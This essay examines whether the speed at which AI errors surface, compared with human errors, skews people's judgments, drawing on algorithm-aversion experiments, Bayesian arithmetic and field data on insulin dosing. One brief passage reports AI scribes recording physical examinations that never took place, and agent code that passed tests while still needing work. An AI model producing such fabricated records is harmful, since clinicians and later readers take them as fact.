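# Does instant feedback bias human judgments of AI error rates against human workers?

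## What is being claimed, and how errors are counted

People often compare AI systems with human workers by error rate, the share of tasks each gets wrong. Most have measured neither rate and instead judge by the mistakes they have come across. People tend to discover AI and human mistakes at different times, and some they never discover. A chatbot answers within seconds, and a user who knows the subject or tries out the answer may spot an error within the same minute. A bookkeeper's wrong entry can stay in the accounts until the next audit.

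The question is whether this gap in timing distorts people's judgment of AI, and in which direction. The usual suspicion is that it makes AI look worse relative to human workers than it is. For example, *When Humans Hallucinate*, a Content Wrangler article for technical writers, says that when an AI system gets something wrong, "the mistake appears immediately", while human errors "often move more slowly" and turn into outdated procedures and office folklore. The article responds to a billboard's argument that nobody would hire an employee who was wrong 10 percent of the time.

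The technology writer Om Malik (2026) made a related complaint after a run of software security failures that companies had blamed on human error. He wrote that people forgive such failures and never hear of most others, because engineers quietly patch them first. Only the quiet patching keeps human errors out of the public's count, since people still know about the failures they forgive.

### Four questions inside the claim

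Researchers can pull the suspicion apart into four questions and test each one separately:

- How many errors does an observer see per hour?
- What share of errors does anyone ever find, and how long after the work?
- How far does each error that a person sees move that person's estimate of the error rate?
- What error rate will the person accept?

Errors per hour depend on speed as well as quality. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of actions on a computer) took 88.6% less time than human workers on the same tasks. An agent that fast, with the same error rate per task as a human, would make nearly nine times as many errors per hour. Someone who watched both for an afternoon would therefore have far more AI mistakes to remember.

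Whether anyone finds an error depends on who checks the work. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. Human work goes through older and more formal checks. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, list copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appellate courts among the systems societies have built to catch human mistakes. An escaped error is one that gets past review and reaches the person who relies on the work. A customer who compares a raw chatbot answer with a company's edited manual is comparing all of the AI's errors with only the escaped errors of the people who wrote the manual. That would bias the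 comparison against the AI even if every error were discovered on the same day.

The effect of a seen error on belief is harder to measure, because experiments often measure behavior instead. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 participants, people who saw more errors used the AI less. They could have thought its error rate was higher, or they could have been less willing to tolerate errors. Asking people to estimate the error rate is more direct. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who had noticed mistakes in an AI's advice put its error rate at 24.4% on average if they had received a warning and 20.5% if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Survey answers are often too vague to show what error rate people have in mind. Kelley and colleagues found that 70% of respondents thought generative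 AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but a person could say that of a system that errs on 1% of tasks or 40%.

### True, known and accepted error rates

The true error rate is the share of tasks that a worker, human or machine, gets wrong, whether or not anyone has found out. The known error rate is the share that someone has found to be wrong by a given date, and it can rise for months after the work is finished. The accepted error rate is the highest rate a person will allow. A person can set this limit without any belief about how well the worker performs.

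*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll in the radiology department of a Copenhagen hospital. On the department's first day of using an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, staff saw it misclassify its first patient. At a morning conference, the researchers asked staff what error rate they would accept on this task from human readers, and then from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted 11.3% on average from humans and 6.8% from AI. They held AI to a stricter standard even though it was about as accurate as humans: the same algorithm had shown a 13% error rate in an earlier validation, and human readers had shown 10% to 14% when compared with experts. The poll was small and informal, and everyone answered the human question first. The researchers also excluded one outlier,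 who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

Other clinicians have also held AI to a higher standard. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted an AI screening tool to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of a diagnostic support tool. But not everyone holds AI to a stricter standard. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that patients with this eye condition cared much more about the error rate and a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu admits to being more lenient with AI. He says his coding agents do things that would get a human fired immediately,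 and he responds by running a thousand more of them.

The error rate people accept also depends on how the AI is used. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people demand more accuracy from AI in their jobs than at home, where mistakes are easier to undo. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds that the tolerable rate of invented citations differs between an exploratory memo and a brief filed with a court.

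Even the known error rate depends on who looks for errors and what standard they apply. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinician's notes from the conversation. AI reviewers working under strict instructions, with clinicians checking samples of the results, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. In a sample of the same notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the reviewers applied. We would therefore learn little from comparing such a figure with a human error rate from a different audit.

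A fair comparison therefore needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the AI system. Preferably, the grading is also blind, meaning that graders do not know whether a person or an AI produced the work. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's comparison that included a human baseline. Reviewers found hallucinations (statements with no basis in the consultation) in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters.

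### Errors per task, per hour and per unit of harm

All three of those rates are measured per task. Errors per hour equal the error rate per task multiplied by the number of tasks per hour, so a fast worker can make fewer errors per task than a slow one but more per hour. A manager needs errors per task to decide who should do the next job, and errors per hour to decide how many people to hire to fix mistakes.

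The choice of unit can greatly change an error rate, and a rate per decision also depends on what counts as a decision. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from about one US traffic death per 100 million miles and assumes 100 driving decisions per mile. This gives one fatal error per 10 billion decisions, a hundredth of the per-mile rate for the same drivers and deaths. A commenter objected that drivers face far fewer than 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since another decision can easily correct most of the bad ones.

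Counting by harm means weighting each error by the damage it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a standard formula from risk analysis:

expected harm per task = chance of a violation × average severity when a violation occurs

A violation in their scheme is a breach of a set limit, such as exposing personal data or deleting files. They keep violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a good average. Aviation regulators similarly set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The worst errors are rare, so someone judging from a few weeks of experience will usually have seen none from either the AI or the human worker.

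### A worked example

Suppose an AI and a human both err on 5% of tasks. The AI does 200 tasks a day, and its manager sees every error at once. The human does 10 tasks a day, and the errors take time to surface. For the human's work, the feedback delay (the time between doing a task and learning whether it was done correctly) follows an exponential distribution with a median of 30 days, so half of the errors still hidden at any moment surface within the next 30 days. Both work for ten days and then stop. The manager keeps counting errors for another 90 days, called the observation window.

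| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in ten days | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors actually made | 100 | 5 |
| Errors known on day 10 | 100 | about 0.5 |
| Known error rate on day 10 | 5% | about 0.5% |
| Known error rate for the same tasks on day 100 | 5% | about 4.4% |

The human figures come from a short formula. Let *p* be the true error rate, *T* the number of days worked, *w* the number of days since the work ended, and λ the discovery rate, which is ln 2 ÷ 30, or about 0.023 per day. An error of age *a* is still hidden with probability e^(−λa). Averaging over tasks spread evenly across the working days gives:

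known error rate = p × [1 − e^(−λw) × (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)]

On day 10, *w* is zero and the bracket is 0.107, so the manager knows of about a tenth of the human's errors. By day 100, three more half-lives have passed, the bracket has risen to 0.888, and the known error rate is 4.4%.

On day 10, the AI looks about nine times as error-prone as a human who is exactly as good. The manager's estimate for the AI is correct, but the estimate for the human is too low, which biases the comparison. A manager who corrected for this by lowering the AI's estimated error rate would compare the two correctly but underestimate both error rates.

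Waiting helps less if the human keeps working, because each new day adds tasks whose errors have had no time to surface. If all work to date is counted, the known error rate would be only about 3% on day 100 and would take a year to reach 4.4%.

Insurers face the same problem, because they have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that no customer has reported yet. Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen (2018), in *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay*, warn that ignoring such events leads to systematic underestimates. Their correction divides the number of events observed so far by the probability that an event would have been observed by now. In the example, the average of 0.54 known errors divided by 0.107 gives back the true five. That works on average, but the number of errors a manager knows of is always a whole number. There is about a 58%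 chance that the manager knows of no human errors on day 10, and the corrected estimate is then still zero. If the manager knows of one, the corrected estimate is more than nine. Crevecoeur and colleagues note that the method is unreliable for recent dates and small counts, both of which apply when someone judges a new colleague.

Errors that never surface are a worse problem, because waiting does not reveal them. If half of the human's errors stayed hidden for good, as when drivers settle a minor collision without reporting it, the known rate would level off at 2.5%, the same as for a worker who makes half as many errors but has all of them discovered. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) states the general result that, without outside information, we cannot use the counts to distinguish a low rate of events from a low rate of reporting.

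This can all happen without prejudice against machines. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell argue in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches* that sound reasoning produces biased judgments when the evidence is lopsided, and they point out that small samples often misrepresent rare events. Even if feedback were instant for both workers, the human in the example would have an error-free first day about 60% of the time, while the AI, with its 200 tasks, would almost never have one.

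A manager who knew about the delay could allow for it. But *Beware of samples!* (2000) argues that people lack the ability to recognize and correct for how their samples came about, which is a reason to doubt that many managers do. The example also assumes a manager with no past experience. Someone who has supervised people for twenty years has seen errors surface in old batches of human work, and probably would not believe a figure of 0.5%. The delay should mislead most when the worker or the task is new, or when most errors tend never to be discovered.

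### When the AI's errors are the late ones

In the example, AI errors show up at once, but many real ones do not. In August 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked code from AI agents by hand. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR estimated that even code that passed the human-written tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work before a project could use it. The tests gave instant feedback that was too favorable. In Fox and colleagues' audit, two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. Once a clinician signs such a note, later readers take the examination as fact.

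Fluent prose makes this worse for users working outside their own field. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes errors that leave no visible trace: "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review."

The result reverses if the delays in the example are swapped. Suppose the AI's errors took a median of 30 days to surface and a supervisor caught the human's at once. On day 10, the AI's known error rate would be about 0.5%, with 89 errors still hidden in its 2,000 tasks. Rapid growth in AI use would then keep its known error rate too low. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018) describe the equivalent effect for disease in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*. Early in an outbreak, deaths lag behind reported cases while the cases multiply, so the simple estimate of the fatality rate is too low, by about 24% with figures based on the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic. By their formula,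 an AI system with the same 30-day median delay and a workload that doubled every six months would have a known error rate of about 4.3% instead of 5% for as long as the growth lasted.

### Aversion, over-trust and errors that stand out

How people respond to the errors they know about is a separate question from how many they know about. One response is algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The best-known evidence for it comes from experiments in which people forecast students' performance. The opposite tendency is algorithm appreciation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm.

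Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, education experts who reviewed a score that was too harsh left it 22% further from the fair mark if it was labelled as AI-given. The label made no clear difference when the score was too lenient.

Error salience is how readily people notice and remember an error. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI's performance at 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see and at 53.0 when it missed people in plain view.

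In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets showed less than half the general public's rate of automation bias, but nearly the same rate of aversion (44.4% against 45.1%). This result fits poorly with *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), which places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum. On a single spectrum, the cadets' lower automation bias should have come with more aversion.

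That experiment counted any rejection of correct algorithmic advice as aversion, which the study acknowledges is a narrow measure. Someone who rejects good advice may dislike algorithms, or may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a record that showed the algorithm's mistakes but not yet the human's. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to control what each participant sees of both parties' mistakes.

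## How confidence falls after a mistake in student forecasts and insulin doses

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion have this kind of control. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to see the model's results, the human's, both or neither before betting.

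### Betting on a person or a model

The 361 participants in Study 1 played the part of business school admissions officers in a university laboratory. They read the application data of past MBA students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. They then forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates on a mix of grades, peer respect and career success. The model used the same data to forecast the same ranks.

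The researchers divided participants into four groups of about 90:

- The control group saw no results.
- The human group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the student's true percentile after each one.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true percentile.
- The model-and-human group made 15 practice forecasts and after each one saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true percentile.

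Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned $1.

Study 4 repeated this with 354 new people, who chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Each new participant saw the same results that the stranger had seen. Studies 3a and 3b took place online, with 410 and 1,036 people, and used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants had ten practice rounds and made one paid forecast. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the payment rule.

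The model did better than the humans in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Seeing a human's results did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

| Study | Extra error in human forecasts | Fall in share choosing the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
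|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students, self or model) | 15% | about 40 points | 3.04 → 2.63 | 2.70 → 2.66 |
| 4 (students, stranger or model) | 15% | about 24 points | 3.30 → 2.87 | 3.11 → 2.97 |
| 3a (airlines, self or model) | 97% | about 13 points | 3.40 → 3.29 | 2.85 → 3.03 |
| 3b (airlines, self or model) | 90% | about 15 points | 3.75 → 3.36 | 2.92 → 2.90 |

The third column compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model's results. Its figures are calculated from the published significance tests and group sizes, assuming that about half of all participants chose the model. They would be slightly smaller if that share were much higher or lower. The confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, compare the control group with people who saw both forecasters.

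Seeing the model's results significantly lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. That study is the closest to a manager's choice between an AI system and an employee. Bets on the model fell less in Study 4 than in Study 1, which suggests that some of the effect in Study 1 came from people's attachment to their own forecasts.

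Participants got feedback on the model and the human equally fast. Those who saw both got the two results after the same forecast, and both forecasters had made the same number of forecasts. Differences in feedback delay or number of forecasts therefore cannot explain why people reacted more strongly to the model's errors. If delay biases people against AI, that bias adds to this reaction.

### How many people saw the model win?

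Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters (83%) saw the model make a smaller average error than the human in the practice rounds. The share was lower in the student task. The group sizes in the published tests imply that only 121 of 179 people (68%) in Studies 1 and 4 saw the model do better, so about a third had a reason to bet on the human.

The researchers repeated their tests without those people. By the same calculation as in the table, the fall in bets on the model shrinks from about 40 points to 33 in Study 1, from 24 to 17 in Study 4, and from 15 to 12 in Study 3b. In Study 3a it shrinks from 13 to 10 and is no longer statistically significant. Most of the aversion therefore remains among people who saw the model do better, but the usual account of the finding slightly overstates it.

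The model's lead was also hard to see in the student task. The model came within 5 percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, against 14% for participants, which is less than one extra hit over 15 rounds. Its lead was much easier to see in the airline task, where it missed by about four ranks and people missed by about eight, and bets fell less than in the student task. This fits the idea that people respond to relative performance when they can see it, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two tasks also differed in their participants and payment rules.

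Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a larger repeat of Study 3a because some earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results. They say they do not know whether the effect would persist if an algorithm were many times more accurate than people.

### What people believed about accuracy

Besides rating their confidence, participants in Studies 1 and 4 estimated how often each forecaster would land within 5 percentiles of the truth. The average estimates in Study 1 were:

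| What participants had seen | Estimated hit rate, model | Estimated hit rate, self |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Only their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| *Actual hit rate* | *17.8%* | *13.8%* |

Every group was too optimistic about both forecasters. People who had seen the model err still overestimated its accuracy, but by less than people who had not, so seeing the errors made their beliefs about the model more accurate.

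People who saw both forecasters were also about right in estimating the model's lead over themselves, which they put at 5 points when it was really 4. People who got no feedback put the lead at more than 9 points.

On average, only the people who had seen the model alone wrongly ranked it below the human. They expected to beat the model by about 4 points. In Study 4, people in the same position expected the stranger to beat it by about 3 points. These gaps are small compared with the spread in people's answers, but both favor the human. They matter for the question of delay because someone who sees an AI system's errors within seconds, while a colleague's errors remain hidden, is in the same position as the people who saw only the model. In these studies, such one-sided evidence was enough to reverse the average ranking.

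People who saw both the model's results and their own estimated, on average, that the model would do better, so a mistaken belief about which was more accurate cannot explain their bets. At $1 per hit over ten forecasts, their estimates imply an expected bonus of $3.67 from the model and $3.16 from themselves. Yet most people who had seen the model's results bet on the human. Participants gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify the choice. That would have made the human look better, which makes the model's lead more convincing. The averages could still hide a group who sincerely thought they were better than the model.

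Most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters also bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people tend to choose a model only when they have more confidence in it than in the human. This is a stricter standard for the model, similar to that of the Copenhagen radiology staff, who reported accepting a lower error rate from AI than from humans. Seeing the model err also reduced bets on it by more than the fall in confidence could explain.

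Two other results suggest that the choice depended on more than how accurate people believed the model was. In Study 2, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, which made success easier. They were less likely to choose the model, although they had about as much confidence in it as the other participants did and more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people used a model more when they could adjust its forecasts. The amount of adjustment allowed made no difference to how open people were to using it. Being able to make tiny changes can hardly have made the model seem much more accurate, so it probably worked by giving people some control.

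Dietvorst later proposed another reason for choosing a worse forecaster. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, he and his colleague Bharti found that people would risk a forecast that was far off for a chance at a nearly perfect one, and he said humans "could knock it out of the park". Someone with that preference could sensibly choose a forecaster with a worse average. But this explanation fits the 2015 results poorly. In the airline task, every group thought the model was more likely to get a state's rank exactly right, including the groups that mostly bet on themselves.

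### How far should confidence fall?

Losing more confidence in a machine than in a person after the same mistakes can be the right response to the evidence, even though it looks like a double standard. We can check this with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief.

Suppose you expect a model to be right 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time. You hold both beliefs as firmly as if you had already watched each of them do 20 tasks. For the model, that means 19 right and 1 wrong, which statisticians write as Beta(19, 1). For the person it means 16 right and 4 wrong, or Beta(16, 4). You then watch each do 15 new tasks, and each gets 12 right. To update, you add the new counts to the old ones:

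model: (19 + 12) ÷ (20 + 15) = 31 ÷ 35 = 88.6%

person: (16 + 12) ÷ (20 + 15) = 28 ÷ 35 = 80%

After the model and the person each make three errors in 15 tasks, the error rate you expect from the model rises 6.4 points, from 5% to 11.4%, while the rate you expect from the person stays at 20%. This difference is not prejudice, because three errors in 15 tasks is the rate you expected from the person and four times the rate you expected from the model.

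The model still ranks higher, however. Each new estimate is an average that gives the old belief a weight of 20/35 and the new record a weight of 15/35, so the model keeps 20/35 of its original 15-point lead, or 8.6 points. A longer record would shrink the lead further but could never reverse it, as long as the two records are the same and you held the two beliefs equally firmly. It is therefore rational here to lose more confidence in the model, but not to reverse the ranking.

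The result depends on holding the two beliefs equally firmly. Suppose your belief about the model is worth only 10 earlier tasks, because you have little experience with such models, and each forecaster then gets just 5 of 15 right. The model's estimate falls to (9.5 + 5) ÷ 25, or 58%, and the person's to (16 + 5) ÷ 35, or 60%, so the ranking reverses without any mistake in reasoning. The reversal requires a poor record, and if both had got 12 of 15 right, the model would still have been ahead.

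The figures of Dietvorst and colleagues give a rough idea of how firmly their participants held each belief. If *b* is the hit rate people expected without feedback, *r* the hit rate they then saw over 15 rounds, and *a* their estimate afterwards, the original belief was worth

15 × (*a* − *r*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

earlier forecasts. For people in Study 1 who saw only their own results, this comes to about 20 forecasts. For those who saw only the model's, it comes to about 9. The corresponding figures in Study 4 are about 41 for the stranger and 19 for the model. These numbers compare the averages of different groups and use the overall hit rates for *r*, so each is uncertain. But in both studies, people held their belief about the model about half as firmly as their belief about the human. The same is true of the people who saw both forecasters.

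That is defensible, because the participants had just heard of the model but had years of experience with their own judgment and other people's. Someone who meets a new AI system is in much the same position and should give its early results more weight than those of an experienced colleague. The change in people's beliefs was therefore mostly reasonable. Their choice to bet on the human after seeing both was harder to defend, because on average it went against their own estimates.

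### Expecting machines to be perfect and people to learn

The example assumes that people expect more of machines. In an influential version of this idea, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), who studied people using automated aids, proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors violate their expectations and stick in memory. An error on an easy task would violate those expectations even more.

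Before any feedback, people in the control group of Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. They thought the model would do much better than they would, but they did not expect it to be nearly perfect. Both estimates were far too high. The model ranked 6 states exactly right, and people ranked about 2. After seeing both forecasters, people still expected about 16 exact ranks from the model and 9 from themselves.

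Other evidence in the same paper fits the explanation less well. At the end of Study 3a, participants rated how the model had performed against their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The average was 2.99 among people who had seen only the model and 3.11 among those who had seen both. If the model had disappointed them, their ratings should have been lower. Participants may have forgotten their original expectations, since people in the similar Study 3b sharply lowered their forecasts of the model's performance after seeing it err.

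*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of forecasting software, suggests that people lose faith in algorithms partly because they doubt that algorithms can learn from their mistakes. If a machine will repeat its error and a person will not, the machine's error is a stronger sign of future mistakes, even when the two errors are the same size.

Participants in the 2015 studies believed that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, rating this ability between 3.67 and 3.91 on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). But they thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested the belief about learning more directly. In five studies with 1,167 participants and tasks from finance and healthcare, people made more use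 of algorithms with a "learning" label than of those without one.

Participants were right that the model in the student task did not learn, but people hardly learned either. In Study 2, participants' average error was 29.1 percentiles in the 15 practice rounds, where they saw the right answer each time, and 28.6 in the paid rounds that followed. They got no feedback during the paid rounds, so they had no way to improve further. Expecting people to learn is reasonable in a job that lasts for years, but it was a poor reason to choose a human over the model in this experiment.

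### When both make the same error

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a study from MIT, told participants how large an error an AI or a human forecaster had previously made. Aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. When the feedback suggested that both had made the same error, participants did not abandon the AI, which suggests that people don't simply tolerate less error from machines. The paper describes participants as "quite rationally updating" their view of the two forecasters' relative competence.

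This conflicts with the claim by Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandon an algorithm more readily than a human after the same mistake. The difference may come from how people learned about the errors. The MIT participants received a direct cue about accuracy. Those in the 2015 studies saw one forecast after another and had to track accuracy themselves, which was hard when the model's lead was less than one extra hit. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) also gave people explicit figures for an algorithm's accuracy, plus feedback for judging their own skill. Participants then relied on the algorithm selectively. Clear figures seem to help people respond to the actual difference in accuracy.

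The MIT study also compared two explanations for aversion. According to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, aversion appeared when the AI's error was larger than the error people expected from a human. It did not always appear when the AI did worse than people expected of it, as it should have if people punish machines for falling short of high expectations.

That finding makes the expected human error rate central to the question. Suppose an AI errs on 8% of tasks and human workers on 10%, but half of the humans' errors are never discovered. People who rely on the known errors will expect humans to err on 5% of tasks. By the MIT study's rule, they will reject the AI even though it errs less, they know its error rate exactly, and they apply the same standard to both. This example is an inference from the study's result, since the experiment did not hide any errors. If the inference is right,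 feedback delay could produce aversion to AI even in people who respond sensibly to everything they know.

### Insulin doses

The choices so far all came from experiments with small stakes, and most people chose only once. Diabetes patients choose insulin doses repeatedly, some with the help of an algorithm. Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, examined 221,000 such decisions to see how patients responded to mistakes.

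Patients were, in effect, more forgiving of the algorithm than of themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the 2015 studies. They increased their use of the algorithm after their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes.

The speed of feedback also cannot explain the difference in insulin dosing, because blood sugar responds over the following hours whether the patient or the algorithm chose the dose. A wrong dose can make a patient seriously ill, so the stakes are far higher than a bonus of a few dollars.

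Field data like this has a selection problem that the laboratory studies avoid. Patients decide when to follow the algorithm, and may rely on it for some meals and on their own judgment for others. Patients who have used an algorithm for months have also chosen to keep it, while people who disliked it early on may have dropped it. Either kind of selection could make patients look more forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than people in general are.

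Lin and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled laboratory experiment. People's reactions to feedback favored humans when they made a one-shot decision, as in the 2015 studies, but favored the algorithm when they made repeated decisions, as in the insulin data. The researchers conclude that performance feedback is not a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms over time.

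It is less clear why repetition should matter. People who make many decisions may keep using an algorithm after an error because they lose little by changing course later. In Study 1 of the 2015 paper, a single choice covered ten forecasts. People making repeated decisions also have more chances to notice their own mistakes.

A small calculation shows how these reactions add up. Suppose a patient follows the algorithm for a share *s* of doses. Each known mistake by the algorithm lowers that share by an amount *d*, and each known mistake by the patient raises it by an amount *u*. If the two make known mistakes at rates *e*(algorithm) and *e*(patient), the share settles where the two pressures balance:

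*s* = *e*(patient) × *u* ÷ [*e*(patient) × *u* + *e*(algorithm) × *d*]

If error rates and reactions are equal, the patient ends up using the algorithm for half of all doses. If patients react one and a half times as strongly to their own mistakes as to the algorithm's, the share rises to 60%. But if half of their own mistakes also go unnoticed, the share falls to about 43%, even though they are still more forgiving of the algorithm. These numbers are invented, and the insulin study did not estimate such a model, but they illustrate how hidden human errors may outweigh a reaction that favors the algorithm.

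Repetition will not always reveal those errors. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker sees how well a machine performed only after choosing to act, for example by taking a biopsy. A doctor who overrules a machine's advice to take a biopsy gets no evidence on whether the machine was right. Insulin patients can check their blood sugar after any dose, so the favorable reaction in the insulin study may not carry over to jobs where people rarely learn the outcome of their decisions.

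### Aversion and appreciation across hundreds of experiments

People do not generally start out averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that even in the 2015 studies, the control groups chose the model more often than the human. Aversion appeared only among participants who had seen the model's results. Other researchers have nevertheless cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

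Logg and colleagues ran six experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. People who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The preference for algorithmic advice was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

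Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment in which people continued to prefer advice from a computer system after seeing it err. So seeing a machine make mistakes does not always make people averse to it.

Two reviews from 2025 combined hundreds of such results. Both measure the preference between AI and humans with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread in people's answers. With a *d* of 0.5, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

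Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analyzed 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and did not think the decision had to be tailored to an individual (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). Knowledge of errors should affect perceived capability, so people could prefer a human to a more capable AI if the AI's errors are easier to discover.

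Appreciation was also stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behavior. In the 2015 studies, many people likewise rated the model at least as highly as the human but then bet on the human. Appreciation was stronger when different groups judged the AI and the human than when each person judged both. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, while aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

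The other review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers two decades of consumers' responses to AI, with 440 effects from 76,142 participants. Consumers were mildly averse on average (*d* = −0.21). They reacted more negatively to AI in transportation and public safety than in business and management. They responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms. The two reviews may have covered different kinds of robots and tasks, since only this one was limited to consumers.

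Neither average measures how people react to a mistake. In many of these experiments, participants choose between a human and an AI without seeing either perform. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. That preference is harder to call a mistake, because the person has no performance record to ignore.

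The consumer review also found that aversion has declined over time, especially in judgments of competence and performance, and was close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies, which fits the contrast between the laboratory forecasts and the insulin data. But as people come to expect more of AI, each error they see should lower their estimate of it by more. In the Bayesian example, if people had expected the model to be right only 80% of the time, seeing it get 12 of 15 tasks right would not have lowered their estimate.

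## Which AI errors people notice and hold against it

Two AI systems with the same error rate can leave different impressions, because people notice and remember some mistakes more easily than others. Psychologists were studying the reasons for this decades before people used chatbots.

### Memorable errors and uncounted successes

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic and tested it in ten studies. In one, 99 people heard a list with 19 names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other, then judged whether it contained more men or more women. Eighty wrongly thought the more famous group was larger. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 more famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

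In another study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. For each letter, most chose the first position, although all five are more common in the third. It is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

If people recalled AI errors as readily as the famous names on the list and human errors as readily as the obscure ones, they would remember about three AI errors for every two human errors, even if the AI and the humans had made the same number. An AI's invented court case may be easier to remember than a colleague's wrong date in a spreadsheet because it makes a better story. But Tversky and Kahneman also cite evidence that people judge relative frequencies quite accurately after seeing many repetitions.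 Availability should therefore mislead an occasional user more than someone who reviews AI output all day.

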